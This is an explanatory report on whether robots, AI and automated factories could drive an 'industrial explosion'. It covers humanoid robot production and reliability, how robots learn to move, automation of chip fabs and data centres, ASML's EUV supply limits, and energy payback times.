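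On questions that Epoch AI helped to write, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus give an 80 percent chance that a company or state will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031, and they expect Chinese firms to supply about 67 percent of precision reducers by the end of 2030. On an older Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), forecasters estimated that 3.47 million robots would be sold for housework alone before 2031. If output followed IDC's path, makers would ship only about a million humanoids for all purposes by then. Each estimate comes from 11 to 31 people, so these forecasts carry little weight.

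Sixteen forecasters on Metaculus also estimated that general-purpose robots will first be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032, almost five years after the surge in Denain and Rivière's scenario. Demand for robots could surge before robots can do construction work, but Binder's four to five years start only once they can.

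## What do robots and automated factories still need people for?

People still do much of the delicate work in robot factories, such as wiring electronics and assembling robot hands, and they adjust and repair the machines. In 2026, several companies announced plants where robots build robots, but the robots do only part of the work. Researchers disagree about the main obstacle. Some think AI cannot yet control robots well enough, while others think robots also need better hands and more durable bodies.

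### Robots that build robots

UBTech, a Shenzhen robot maker, opened a plant in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. It can make 10,000 humanoids a year, and one leaves the line every ten minutes. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), UBTech's own humanoids work with human operators to unload and stack pallets, load goods and carry materials.

For final assembly, 曹 (2026), in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, lists robot arms that can work safely beside people, powered lifting aids, driverless carts, and workbenches that rotate to allow assembly from any side. A person usually guides a lifting aid, so people probably do much of the fitting. Each finished robot then undergoes a test lasting more than four hours and a surface inspection in a tunnel of lights. An automated warehouse stores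 up to 112 robots on 65 square metres.

UBTech's two output figures, one robot every ten minutes and 10,000 a year, suggest that the plant does not run around the clock. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, which is less than a full-time employee works in a year. Running day and night, the plant would make more than 52,000. A plant that depends on people would normally run one shift a day, but UBTech may have planned for the orders it expects. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

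The Chinese carmaker XPeng started its own production line in September for a humanoid robot called IRON. XPENG (2026) announced that the line's core processes were more than 80 percent automated, but did not define those processes or describe the remaining work. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that the first IRON went through automated final assembly and walked off the line. Until then, the industry had relied on small batches and partly manual assembly.

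XPeng has since moved the start of mass production from the end of 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in November that the assembly line was fully automated, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). He also said that nearly 10,000 engineers and production staff from the car business were supporting the robot's development. So an automated line can still depend on many people to design the product and get the line working.

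Agile Robots, a company that grew out of German aerospace research, makes robot arms and a humanoid called Agile ONE in Munich. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes production lines where robots assemble other robots, while people assemble the robots' hands and do the final assembly.

People do similar work on a production line in Foshan, in southern China, that opened in March 2026 as the country's first "fully automated" line for humanoid robots. According to the industry blog Xpert.Digital, engineers there adjust the workstations, wire sensitive electronics by hand and clamp the finished robots into test frames. Driverless vehicles move the robots between stations.

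These lines mainly assemble parts made elsewhere. A pilot line in Beijing builds each humanoid from more than 1,000 parts stored in a warehouse in the same building, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The published descriptions of the Liuzhou and XPeng lines cover assembly, testing and storage, but do not describe robots making the motors, gearboxes, sensors and chips. In terms of closure, the plants resemble the laboratory robots that copied themselves from prebuilt modules, except that people help with the assembly.

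Companies have made similar claims for decades, and FANUC's "unmanned" robot plant of 1980 was still expected to need up to 200 supervisory staff. Neither XPENG's announcement about its line nor Gasgoo's report on Liuzhou gives comparable staffing numbers, which would show how much has changed since then.

### How much work humanoids do

The companies that make humanoids have been fairly frank about how little work their robots do. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had been confident that several thousand of its Optimus robots would be doing useful things by the end of 2025. On the company's January 2026 earnings call, Electrek (2026) reports, he said that Optimus had done some basic tasks but was "not in usage in our factories in a material way"; the robots were there mostly to learn.

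Tesla announced at the same time that it would convert the Model S and Model X lines at its plant in Fremont, California, into a factory to make a million Optimus robots a year. Executives expected a slow start (MarketBeat, 2026). Production had begun by October, but Tesla did not publish any orders or say how many robots it had made. Musk told investors that the design was still changing and that the AI needed much more work before Optimus would be useful for open-ended tasks (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). He now expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

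UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, takes this as a sign in its comment *UBTech* that humanoids are still at an early prototype stage. UBTech had an incentive to make its product look good, so this unflattering figure is more convincing than most company statements.

Price and speed together determine whether such a robot is worth buying. UBTech's 921 full-size robots brought in 590 million yuan, or roughly $95,000 each. Binder calculates that a $100,000 robot working at half human speed would pay for itself in 40 weeks if it ran without a break and replaced labour at $30 an hour. At $10 an hour, payback would take more than two years. The robot would also have to stop to recharge. XPeng's IRON needs 20 minutes of charging for every hour and a half of operation, so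 it can work at most 82 percent of the time.

A few factories use robots of this kind. In August 2025, the Shanghai firm AgiBot announced that the car-parts maker Fulin had bought nearly 100 of its two-armed, wheeled robots. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) calls this China's first large commercial deployment of such machines, but does not report how well they work. Hyundai plans to use the humanoid Atlas at its car plant near Savannah, Georgia, by 2028. The American company Agility has tested its Digit robot in Amazon warehouses and plans to use more of the robots at Toyota's Canadian plants.

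Manufacturing Dive (2026) reported these American plans from an industry conference in June. Mikell Taylor, who directs robotics strategy at General Motors, said there that companies were trying out AI-driven robots in test areas but that she didn't think anyone had deployed them. AgiBot's sale seems to contradict her, unless the robots at Fulin are also a trial.

BMW Group says that as robots take over lifting and bending, staff at its Leipzig plant will increasingly steer workflows, check quality and bring new technology into use. Robots need even closer supervision in homes. A cleaning service in Beijing sends a human cleaner along with a robot that can sort shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags.

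That example comes from *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026), which also covers who buys humanoids. State-owned enterprises placed many of the Chinese orders in 2025, for power plants, data centres and entertainment. American researchers buy humanoids from the Chinese firm Unitree because they are a cheap way to test new software, according to Fortune (2025). Unitree took in 1.7 billion yuan in 2025 and made a profit. A robot maker can therefore grow quickly before its robots replace many workers.

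Simpler robots do far more of the world's factory work than humanoids do. Chinese companies made 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, 28.5 percent more than a year earlier, while makers worldwide shipped only tens of thousands of humanoids. Jim Brown of Teradyne Robotics, who spoke on the same panel as Taylor, pointed out that a humanoid uses a lot of power just to stand. He thought many other machines could do the same jobs.

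Lee makes a similar argument for expecting people to keep a small share of most jobs. He said a fixed robot can often do 90 percent of a task more cheaply and reliably than a humanoid if a person carries the box of parts over to it. But carrying materials is the work UBTech gives its humanoids in Liuzhou. If they become fast and reliable at it, one of Lee's main examples of work left for people will no longer hold.

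### How robots learn to move

An ordinary factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, so it works well when every part arrives in the same position but fails when something is out of place. Most of the new humanoids are meant to cope with such changes by using a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The network, called a *vision-language-action model*, receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bolt in the tray" and calculates how each joint should move next. It repeats this several times a second or more as the images change.

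Training usually has three stages:

1. The network learns from large collections of images and text. This teaches it what a bolt and a tray look like, but not how to pick up a bolt.
2. People demonstrate tasks, often by steering a robot remotely. A computer records the images, the instruction and the movements, and the network learns to predict the movements from the rest. This is *imitation learning*.
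3. The robot practises on its own, in a simulation or in the real world, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This is *reinforcement learning*.

The third stage, practice, helps with a weakness of the second, copying people. A robot that copies people will sooner or later make a small mistake, such as gripping a bolt at an angle. If the people demonstrating the task never gripped it that way, the robot has no example of what to do next and may make things worse. Practice exposes the robot to its own mistakes, so it can learn to correct them.

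Tesla plans to follow this pattern, starting with human data and then having Optimus practise extensively in simulation and in the real world. Musk said that Tesla has no large fleet of robots in use to supply training data, as its cars do. The company therefore plans an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise many kinds of tasks, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

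Other companies also build robots partly to train robots. The Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes a training centre with full-size copies of 16 settings, including factories and homes, where humanoids practise wiping tables and sorting rubbish. UBTech's second-largest order of 2025 came from a data-collection centre in Zigong. It was worth 159 million yuan, about a fifth of that year's orders for UBTech's Walker robots, according to figures in AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*.

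Robot developers had no stock of recorded movements and forces comparable to the existing text that chatbot developers could start with, so companies have to pay for people and machines to produce one. Eric Guo, head of the Shenzhen company AI² Robotics, told Chan that robots need data from many different places to learn more than single tasks, and that collecting enough could take years. If robots become useful enough to sell in large numbers, their daily work will provide much more data, and progress could speed up. XPeng is counting on this and will first put IRON to work in its own showrooms.

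Demonstration videos are poor evidence of how far this training has come. Cotra cited videos from Google DeepMind in which robots handled slight changes in their surroundings, and Musk has promised a video of Optimus doing things that nobody programmed in advance. Such videos can show that a robot is able to do something new, but not how often it fails or how many attempts came before the successful one.

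### Why reliability matters

Taylor said that an 80 percent success rate is amazing for a robot in the laboratory but "is failure in production". A warehouse robot with that rate would mishandle one package in five. She said that AI-driven robots still make silly choices about how to pick up a package.

The problem gets worse when a job has many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without a failure is *p*^*n*. At 99 percent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

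A factory can keep such a robot working if a person steps in after each failure. Reliability then determines how many people the factory needs. The last column of the table shows how many robots one person could look after, assuming that a step takes ten seconds, a person needs one minute to fix a failure, and no two robots fail at the same time.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Average working time between failures | Robots per person |
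|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | under 2 minutes | 3 |
| 99% | 37% | 17 minutes | 18 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 2.8 hours | 170 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 28 hours | 1,700 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the last percent matters for an industrial explosion. At 99 percent, a million robots would need more than 50,000 helpers, and doubling the robots would double the helpers needed. At 99.99 percent, about 600 helpers would be enough for a million robots.

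A robot doesn't have to be nearly perfect on the first attempt if it can correct itself. Suppose it succeeds at a step 99 percent of the time, always notices a failure, and can try once more with the same chance of success. Both attempts then fail in only one of every 10,000 steps, which matches the last row of the table. But this doesn't work if the first attempt breaks the part, or if both attempts fail for the same reason, such as the robot misidentifying the part.

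Lee doubts that anyone can predict how long the last improvements will take. Ten years ago, he said, Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 percent of situations correctly, and it proved very hard to estimate when they would reach 99.99 percent. Waymo did eventually remove the human drivers, so the example is better evidence of a long delay than of a permanent limit.

Robots that break down often also need more people to repair them. Lee described a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor wears out. If each robot broke down weekly and a repair took four hours, a technician who worked 2,000 hours a year could maintain about ten robots, and a million robots would need about 100,000 technicians. If each robot broke down once a year, 2,000 technicians would be enough.

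More complex robots are more likely to break down. IRON can move in 76 independent ways, 42 of them in its two hands. If each of the 76 joints had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, more than half of IRON robots would have at least one failed joint that month. A robot with simple grippers has fewer joints that can fail, so it might do more work over a year than one with better hands.

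### Is the problem the mind or the body?

Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the AI that controls robots. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but these robots are not very useful. If better AI could make them useful, there would soon be many bodies for it to operate. She compares humanoids to self-driving cars, which she thinks were also held back mainly by software. She expects training on an ever wider range of physical tasks to produce general skill, much as training on a wide range of text gave AI systems many abilities at about the same time.

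The comparison with cars has a weakness. People had driven cars for a century before computers did, which showed that the vehicle was good enough and lacked only a computer that could drive it. Nobody has comparable experience of controlling humanoid robots through a full range of manual jobs, so there is less evidence that their bodies are good enough.

Binder's examples of remote manipulators and amputees' hooks partly fill this gap. A skilled mind can evidently do a lot with a crude gripper, so robots may not need humanlike hands for many jobs. But both examples involve some sense of touch. A cable-operated hook lets the wearer feel the pull on the cable, and the early manipulators passed forces back to the operator's hands through mechanical links. The examples are therefore stronger evidence that robots could do without fingers than that they could do without touch.

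The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the opposing argument, which centres on touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, summarised it as a problem of both hardware and data. People rely on a complex sense of touch to handle objects, and engineers lack sensors that can record the same signals. A robot that learns from video therefore never receives the information that guided the person's fingers. If Brooks is right, more training on video will not be enough.

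Collier also mentioned the common reply that robots can use different senses from ours. Self-driving cars make up for the limits of their cameras with radar and laser sensors, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared ones. Companies have begun to add touch to their robots, and IRON has more than 1,500 touch points. However, He Xiaopeng said at its presentation that its hands' abilities were still at an early stage. IRON will start as a shopping assistant and tour guide, jobs that mostly involve walking and talking.

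Lee agrees with Brooks that robot hands are a problem. He said dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. He puts even more weight on cost and durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. He thinks engineers may need an entirely different technology to match the body, and compares the problem to building a machine that flies and lands like a bird, which aircraft makers still cannot do.

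Lee's example is Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver meals on pavements. He wrote about them six years before the debate and expected them to spread everywhere, because the hardware already worked. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still far from common. Lee could not say exactly why, but he suspected a combination of poor reliability, the human labour needed for maintenance, and low profits. The case is good evidence that a robot that works can still spread slowly, but it does not show that durability was the cause.

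Tesla's experience gives both sides some support. Musk named AI, mechanical reliability and service life as Tesla's remaining problems. Tesla's executives said that most of the robot's mechanical and electrical design was nearly settled, but that the hand remained the hardest part of the hardware because of its special gears, structure and need for durability. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, sees XPeng and Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, facing the same hurdles. These hardware problems are hard to reconcile with the view that today's humanoids lack only good software. But better AI could make up for some hardware defects, by gripping more carefully or by noticing that a motor is wearing out.

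Lee accepts that the reverse is also possible. If companies could make many cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands, he said, factories could redesign their machines with bigger knobs and still get a lot of value from the robots. He would take a rapid rise in humanoid numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Shipments are now rising fast, but most of the robots go to research, entertainment and data collection. His test therefore needs a narrower measure, such as how many more humanoids factories buy after using their first ones for a year.

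Remote control offers a more direct way to settle the dispute. Researchers could choose a set of jobs, such as wiring a cabinet, replacing a worn motor and assembling a robot hand, and compare how well they are done by people working by hand, people steering a robot, and AI controlling the same robot. If people did almost as well through the robot as by hand, while the AI did much worse, control would be the main limit. If skilled operators were also slow and clumsy through the robot, better AI alone would probably not be enough. The operators would need equipment that let them feel what the robot touches, because otherwise researchers could mistake a poor remote connection for a poor robot body.

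Cotra has asked for a graph tracking improvements in robot hands, and wants to know whether engineers could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If they could, the remaining problem would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. Otherwise, an excellent hand would require an invention, which nobody can forecast from production figures.

None of these tests would measure durability. To measure it, companies would have to publish how many hours their robots run between breakdowns and how many hours of human labour each repair takes. Repairs would take less human labour if robots could replace one another's worn motors and hands, but this requires the kind of delicate work that Agile Robots still leaves to people.

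## Could chips be made and data centres kept running without people?

No chip plant runs without people today. In the newest plants, machines carry, process and inspect the silicon with almost no human handling, but engineers and technicians install and service the machines and work out why chips fail. Several manufacturers want to automate much of this work by 2030. So far they have made more progress on analysis and scheduling than on repairs.

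### Inside a chip plant

A chip plant, or *fab*, starts with wafers, polished discs of silicon up to 30 centimetres across that each yield many chips. Vehicles on ceiling rails pick up the wafers in sealed pods, carry them across the plant and lower them to the next machine. SEMES, a South Korean supplier, had shipped 10,000 of these vehicles by 2024, according to Digital Today.

Each wafer then goes through a short cycle many times:

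1. A machine coats the wafer with a thin film.
2. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive layer on top.
3. An etching machine removes material where the pattern leaves it exposed.
4. Instruments measure the result and look for defects.

An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so a wafer spends roughly three months in the plant. Software decides which pod of wafers goes to which machine. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, says in its annual report for 2025 that AI helps with this scheduling, detects failing equipment and inspects wafers for defects. AI also estimates measurements from sensor readings, which saves time because not every wafer has to be measured.

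Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* reports that a TSMC executive put the number of machines at 2,000 to 5,000 and said AI reduces the need for engineers on site. But an engineer in Taiwan who adjusts a machine in America is still operating it, so remote control mainly changes where people work rather than whether the plant needs them.

TSMC's workforce is still growing. The figures below cover the whole company, including research and office staff, so they do not show how many people one fab needs.

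| Job | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| **Total** | **83,825** | **90,557** | **+8%** |

Revenue rose by 32 percent over the same year, partly because of higher prices and more valuable products, but the number of technicians barely changed. This fits a company that has automated much of the routine work on the factory floor. The number of professionals grew five times as fast as the number of technicians.

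Job advertisements show some of what these people do. Handshake's *Module Equipment Engineer (Taiwan-US Rotation)* lists installing and testing new machines, solving critical faults and reducing defects. Reducing defects raises the *yield*, the share of chips that work, but it is hard because a fault found in the final test may come from any of hundreds of earlier steps. The duties in TSMC's *AMHS Technician, Semiconductor*, an advertisement for its Arizona site, include maintaining the automated wafer carriers and moving wafers by hand when necessary.

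### Maintenance by robot

Machines in a fab need regular servicing. A technician has to open the equipment, clean it, replace worn parts and recalibrate it. SEMI, the industry's trade association, considers this a key obstacle to a fully autonomous fab. According to Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, more than 97 percent of component logistics is unsuitable for robots, so people still do the last stage of the work by hand. The white paper, from April 2026, found that the industry took more than eight years on average to put common standards into practice after recognising the need for them.

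SEMI blames a lack of standards rather than a lack of technology. Manufacturers build machines that robots cannot easily open, and each uses its own data formats and packaging. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* gives the same explanation for why automated maintenance has not got beyond isolated pilot projects. SEMI develops standards, so it has a reason to favour this explanation. The explanation is still plausible, since the overhead vehicles work well partly because the pods they carry have a standard shape.

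In December 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a mobile robot arm that does the precise handling needed to clean etching chambers and replace parts that wear out. A Samsung manager quoted by The Robot Report called it a milestone on the way to the autonomous fab. A person still controls the arm, as Price (2024) explained in *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*.

The companies' targets are more ambitious. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* relays Korean press reports that Samsung wants fully unmanned chip plants by 2030. Samsung (2026) promised "AI-driven factories" across all its manufacturing by the same year, with humanoid and specialised robots to operate lines, move materials and do assembly. The announcement does not set a goal for chip plants in particular or promise to remove the staff.

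SK hynix, a South Korean maker of the memory chips that AI processors need, also wants an autonomous fab by 2030. Its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, said that AI had cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*. The company plans to add robots later in areas that still depend heavily on people. TrendForce reports that SK hynix is testing AI agents on its production equipment and has tied some engineers' performance targets to deploying the agents.

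If SEMI's eight-year gap is typical, an unmanned fab by 2030 looks unlikely unless the changes it requires were well under way by 2022. A more realistic outcome of these plans is a fab with far fewer people per wafer. Outsiders could track this trend by dividing a chipmaker's wafer capacity by its number of employees. TSMC could make over 17 million wafers in 2025, or about 190 per employee.

### Would automation produce more chips?

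In his debate with Cotra, Lee asked whether a fab would run dramatically faster without its staff. If not, he said, the owner would save little besides some salaries. TSMC's accounts suggest that those savings would be small relative to revenue. Its revenue per employee was about NT$42 million in 2025, or roughly $1.3 million, so even an average pay package of $100,000 would be less than a tenth of revenue.

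Cotra replied that the main gain would come from having more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and Collier pointed out that attempts to build chip plants in America keep running into a shortage of trained workers. Doh told a conference in March that new fabs take a long time to build and bring up to speed, so SK hynix also has to get more out of its existing ones (The Korea Times, 2026). If technicians repair a machine in half the time, it spends more hours making chips. Automation can therefore raise output in existing plants, though faster repairs can only recover the hours when machines now stand idle.

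### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee suspects that expertise is the scarce resource. He thought that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. His reason was that so much of the knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people have it from experience and have never written it down.

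Cotra answered that AI companies would already have trained their systems on this work, because automating it is profitable. She added that very capable AI could learn what it did not know by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

Whether chips could be made without people depends partly on how much of the workers' knowledge is recorded. Much of it already is. TSMC's staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company is combining generative AI with its engineers' expertise to analyse production problems faster. It is also turning accumulated experience into standard software procedures. But staff register a trade secret only if they notice that it is worth recording. Cameras and sensors would have to capture the adjustments that technicians make without thinking, or a robot would have to learn them by practising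 the same work.

TSMC still relies on people to pass on knowledge. It is starting up five sections of its newest fabs at the same time, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* attributes this partly to a programme in which researchers and factory staff work as one team. The researchers' involvement suggests that written instructions alone are not enough.

Trial and error is also limited by how long chips take to make. An experiment whose result appears only in the finished chip takes about three months, however intelligent the experimenter is, so only four rounds fit in a year. An AI could run many experiments in parallel and learn from measurements taken during production, so it would need fewer rounds than a human team. The experiments would still use wafers and machine time that could have gone into production.

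Lee's scenario is also harsher than the one Cotra expects. If AI takes over the work while the engineers are still there, it can ask them questions and watch them correct its mistakes. Lee allowed for this, saying that some AI might already have the information the others need. Imagining that people suddenly disappear is the right way to test whether AI is self-sufficient, but a poor way to estimate how long gradual automation would take.

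### A few suppliers

A fab without workers would still need machines and materials from outside. The most advanced chips require *extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography*, which prints patterns with light of a very short wavelength. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of EUV machines, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*.

EUV light is hard to produce and harder to direct. In ASML's machines, a laser turns tiny droplets of molten tin into glowing plasma 60,000 times a second. Almost every material absorbs the light, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses. The German company ZEISS makes these mirrors with more than 100 precisely engineered layers. ASML's first prototype light source delivered one watt in 2010. About sixteen years later, the company demonstrated 1,000 watts, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode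 Past Logic for the First Time*.

ASML can build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to raise that capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028, which would bring it to about 110 machines a year. By October, the company was warning that demand would exceed its planned capacity in both 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers were eager to secure machines for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

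Other parts of the supply chain have more suppliers. TSMC lists five major suppliers each for blank wafers, chemicals, gases, lithographic materials and polishing supplies, and describes most of these markets as balanced. The list may make supply look more secure than it is, since five suppliers can depend on the same company further up the chain. Shortages also occur in unexpected places. In *The Future Of EUV*, Malik mentions an insulating film for AI hardware that comes from a manufacturer of the food seasoning MSG.

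Cost is a poor measure of how much such items matter. Suppose a film accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a processor. Doubling the film's price would make the processor only 0.1 percent more expensive, but losing half the film supply, with no substitute, would halve processor output. Spending more could not make up the shortfall until another film plant was built.

### The dispute over chips and growth

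Binder's growth model cannot represent a shortage of this kind. One reader thought the difficulty of doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, but Binder expected a larger chip industry to make up for the long waits.

To illustrate Binder's point, suppose that the economy doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build and start up. To keep pace, chip capacity must be eight times as large in three years, so the plants under construction must have seven times the capacity of those in operation. If working fabs were 1 percent of the economy's capital, the unfinished ones would tie up at most another 7 percent, which a fast-growing economy could afford.

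The reader doubted that money could buy such an expansion on schedule, and thought chips might limit the fourth doubling even if they did not limit the first. But on balance the same reader expected a fairly fast industrial explosion despite chips, so the two disagreed less than their exchange suggests.

Present plans fall far short of annual doubling. If ASML's output of EUV machines grows 30 percent a year, it doubles every 2.6 years and takes more than ten years to double four times. Binder's economy, doubling every year, would take four years. Chip output can grow faster than machine output because old machines keep working and new ones process more wafers per hour, but this is unlikely to close the whole gap.

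New fabs also take years to build. Song (2026) reports that SK hynix announced two in August 2026, one due to open its clean room, the dust-free production area, in 2028 and the other due to start operating in 2029. The company had earlier brought forward the first clean room at its new Yongin site by three months, to February 2027, according to Argus Media's *S Korea's SK Hynix invests $15bn in semiconductor plant* (2026).

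These plans reflect what companies want to build as well as what they can build. SK hynix's investment comes with a forecast that demand for memory will grow by 19 percent a year until 2030, doubling in four years. SK hynix and another memory maker, Micron, have said that the shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030. Yet Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* suggests that chipmakers may be holding back because earlier booms ended in gluts. If so, a government or company could speed them up by guaranteeing to buy their output.

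ASML's plans provide some evidence that a supplier under pressure can move faster. The company aims to cut the time it takes to build and test an EUV machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The same assembly halls could then produce about 40 percent more machines, but this would be a one-time gain, and ZEISS and the other suppliers would have to keep up.

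Industry-wide figures show that making chips would not use up a large share of an automated economy's steel, buildings and machinery, but they don't show whether production of EUV machines could double from 65 a year to 130 and then 260. Binder said he would separate chip-making from the larger sector that contains it, but his steady-growth calculation would still allow an industry to expand at any speed as long as it gets the inputs and construction time it needs. A better test would list the machines, mirrors and films individually, with the fastest expansion each supplier has achieved.

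When chips become scarce also depends on how much computing each robot needs. Using Binder's figure of 30 robots per server, with eight AI processors in each server, ten million robots would need about 2.7 million processors. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, they would need about 270 million, and a chip shortage could limit even the first large wave of robots.

### Older chips as a way round

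Another reader asked Binder whether he distinguished advanced chips from chips in general, since production of older kinds may be much easier to scale up. According to Malik, only the last few generations of chip processes, which the industry labels as below 7 nanometres, require EUV. Older processes use deep ultraviolet light. ASML can build about 130 of its best deep ultraviolet machines in 2026, twice its EUV capacity, and other companies also make deep ultraviolet machines.

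Older chips are good enough for most of a robot's body, including motor controllers, power electronics and many sensors, which do not need the finest patterns. AI processors are harder to replace because older chips use more silicon and electricity for the same calculation. In Binder's model, a robot draws about 1 kilowatt and its share of a server draws about 0.4. If older processors needed four times as much power, the server share would rise to 1.6 kilowatts and the total would rise from 1.4 to 2.6. Using older designs would therefore ease the shortage of EUV machines, but in this example it would nearly double the electricity each robot requires. It would also take more wafers, and therefore more fabs.

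That may be a worthwhile trade-off for an economy with plenty of power and no way to get more EUV machines. With that option, a lack of advanced lithography is unlikely to stop growth completely, though growth would be slower than in Binder's estimate.

### Keeping a data centre running

Software can fix most faults in a data centre without anyone touching the hardware, for example by restarting a frozen server or moving its work elsewhere. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and software dealt with nearly all of them without much human help. People still have to replace processors, power supplies and memory modules that have failed for good, as well as damaged cables, leaking coolant pipes and worn pumps.

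Robots can handle data-centre hardware when the objects are uniform. Robot arms have fetched tape cartridges in data archives for decades, because every cartridge has the same shape and fits the same type of slot. Servers vary much more, and their cables are awkward to grip. The redesign that made NVIDIA's racks quicker to assemble probably also makes them easier for a robot to service. Chinese state-owned companies ordered humanoid robots for data centres in 2025, but the orders don't show that the robots can replace a failed part.

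A data centre could also run for a while without repairs, leaving broken servers in place. If a fraction *f* of the servers fails each year, the share still working after *t* years is *e*^(−*ft*). The failure rates in this table are illustrative.

| Servers lost per year | Working after 3 years | Working after 10 years | Time until half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 35 years |
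| 5% | 86% | 61% | 14 years |
| 10% | 74% | 37% | 7 years |

In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed, nitrogen-filled container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and ran it for two years without a visit. The company reported that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. These were ordinary servers cooled by the sea, so the result may not carry over to densely packed AI racks, but it shows that engineers can design data centres to run for long periods without maintenance on site.

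Real centres would probably stop sooner than the table suggests, because servers share equipment. Suppose a hall depends on one cooling pump with a failure rate of 10 percent a year. The pump has a 26 percent chance of breaking within three years, which would force every server in the hall to shut down. A second pump that can take over the full load reduces the chance of a shutdown to about 7 percent, if the two fail independently. Switches, transformers and the outside power supply need similar backups. Running unattended for a few years therefore looks feasible for a centre designed to do so, but much less feasible for one that relies on technicians.

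Spare equipment only delays the need for new chips. If 10 percent of processors are lost each year, a stock of one million needs about 100,000 replacements a year to stay the same size, and a fab has to make them all.

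## Could energy and raw materials keep pace?

Energy and raw materials would probably not prevent an automated economy from growing several times over, but they could slow it. An economy powered by solar farms like today's would take well over a year to double. Oil could not support an economy much more than twice the present size, and copper would become several times harder to mine. Doubling within weeks would require solar equipment that nobody has yet made in quantity.

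### Energy payback time

The *energy payback time* of an energy system is the time it needs to produce the energy that was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. (A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules.)

Payback time caps growth because existing panels have to supply the energy for new ones. If all their output went into making more panels, the stock would grow at a rate of 0.1 per day and double in about a week. In general, if a share *s* of the energy goes into expansion and the payback time is *T*, the energy supply can grow no faster than *s*/*T*. With a payback time of 1.6 years and a fifth of the output reinvested, the supply would take at least five and a half years to double.

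Binder extends this idea to other industries in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, posted in June 2026. He asks how long each industry's equipment would need to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including whatever its suppliers use. The table compares today's energy mix with an economy that runs entirely on electricity from ordinary solar farms. Both cases assume that robots do all the work and that plants run at emergency utilisation.

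| Industry | Payback time, today's energy mix | Payback time, all solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

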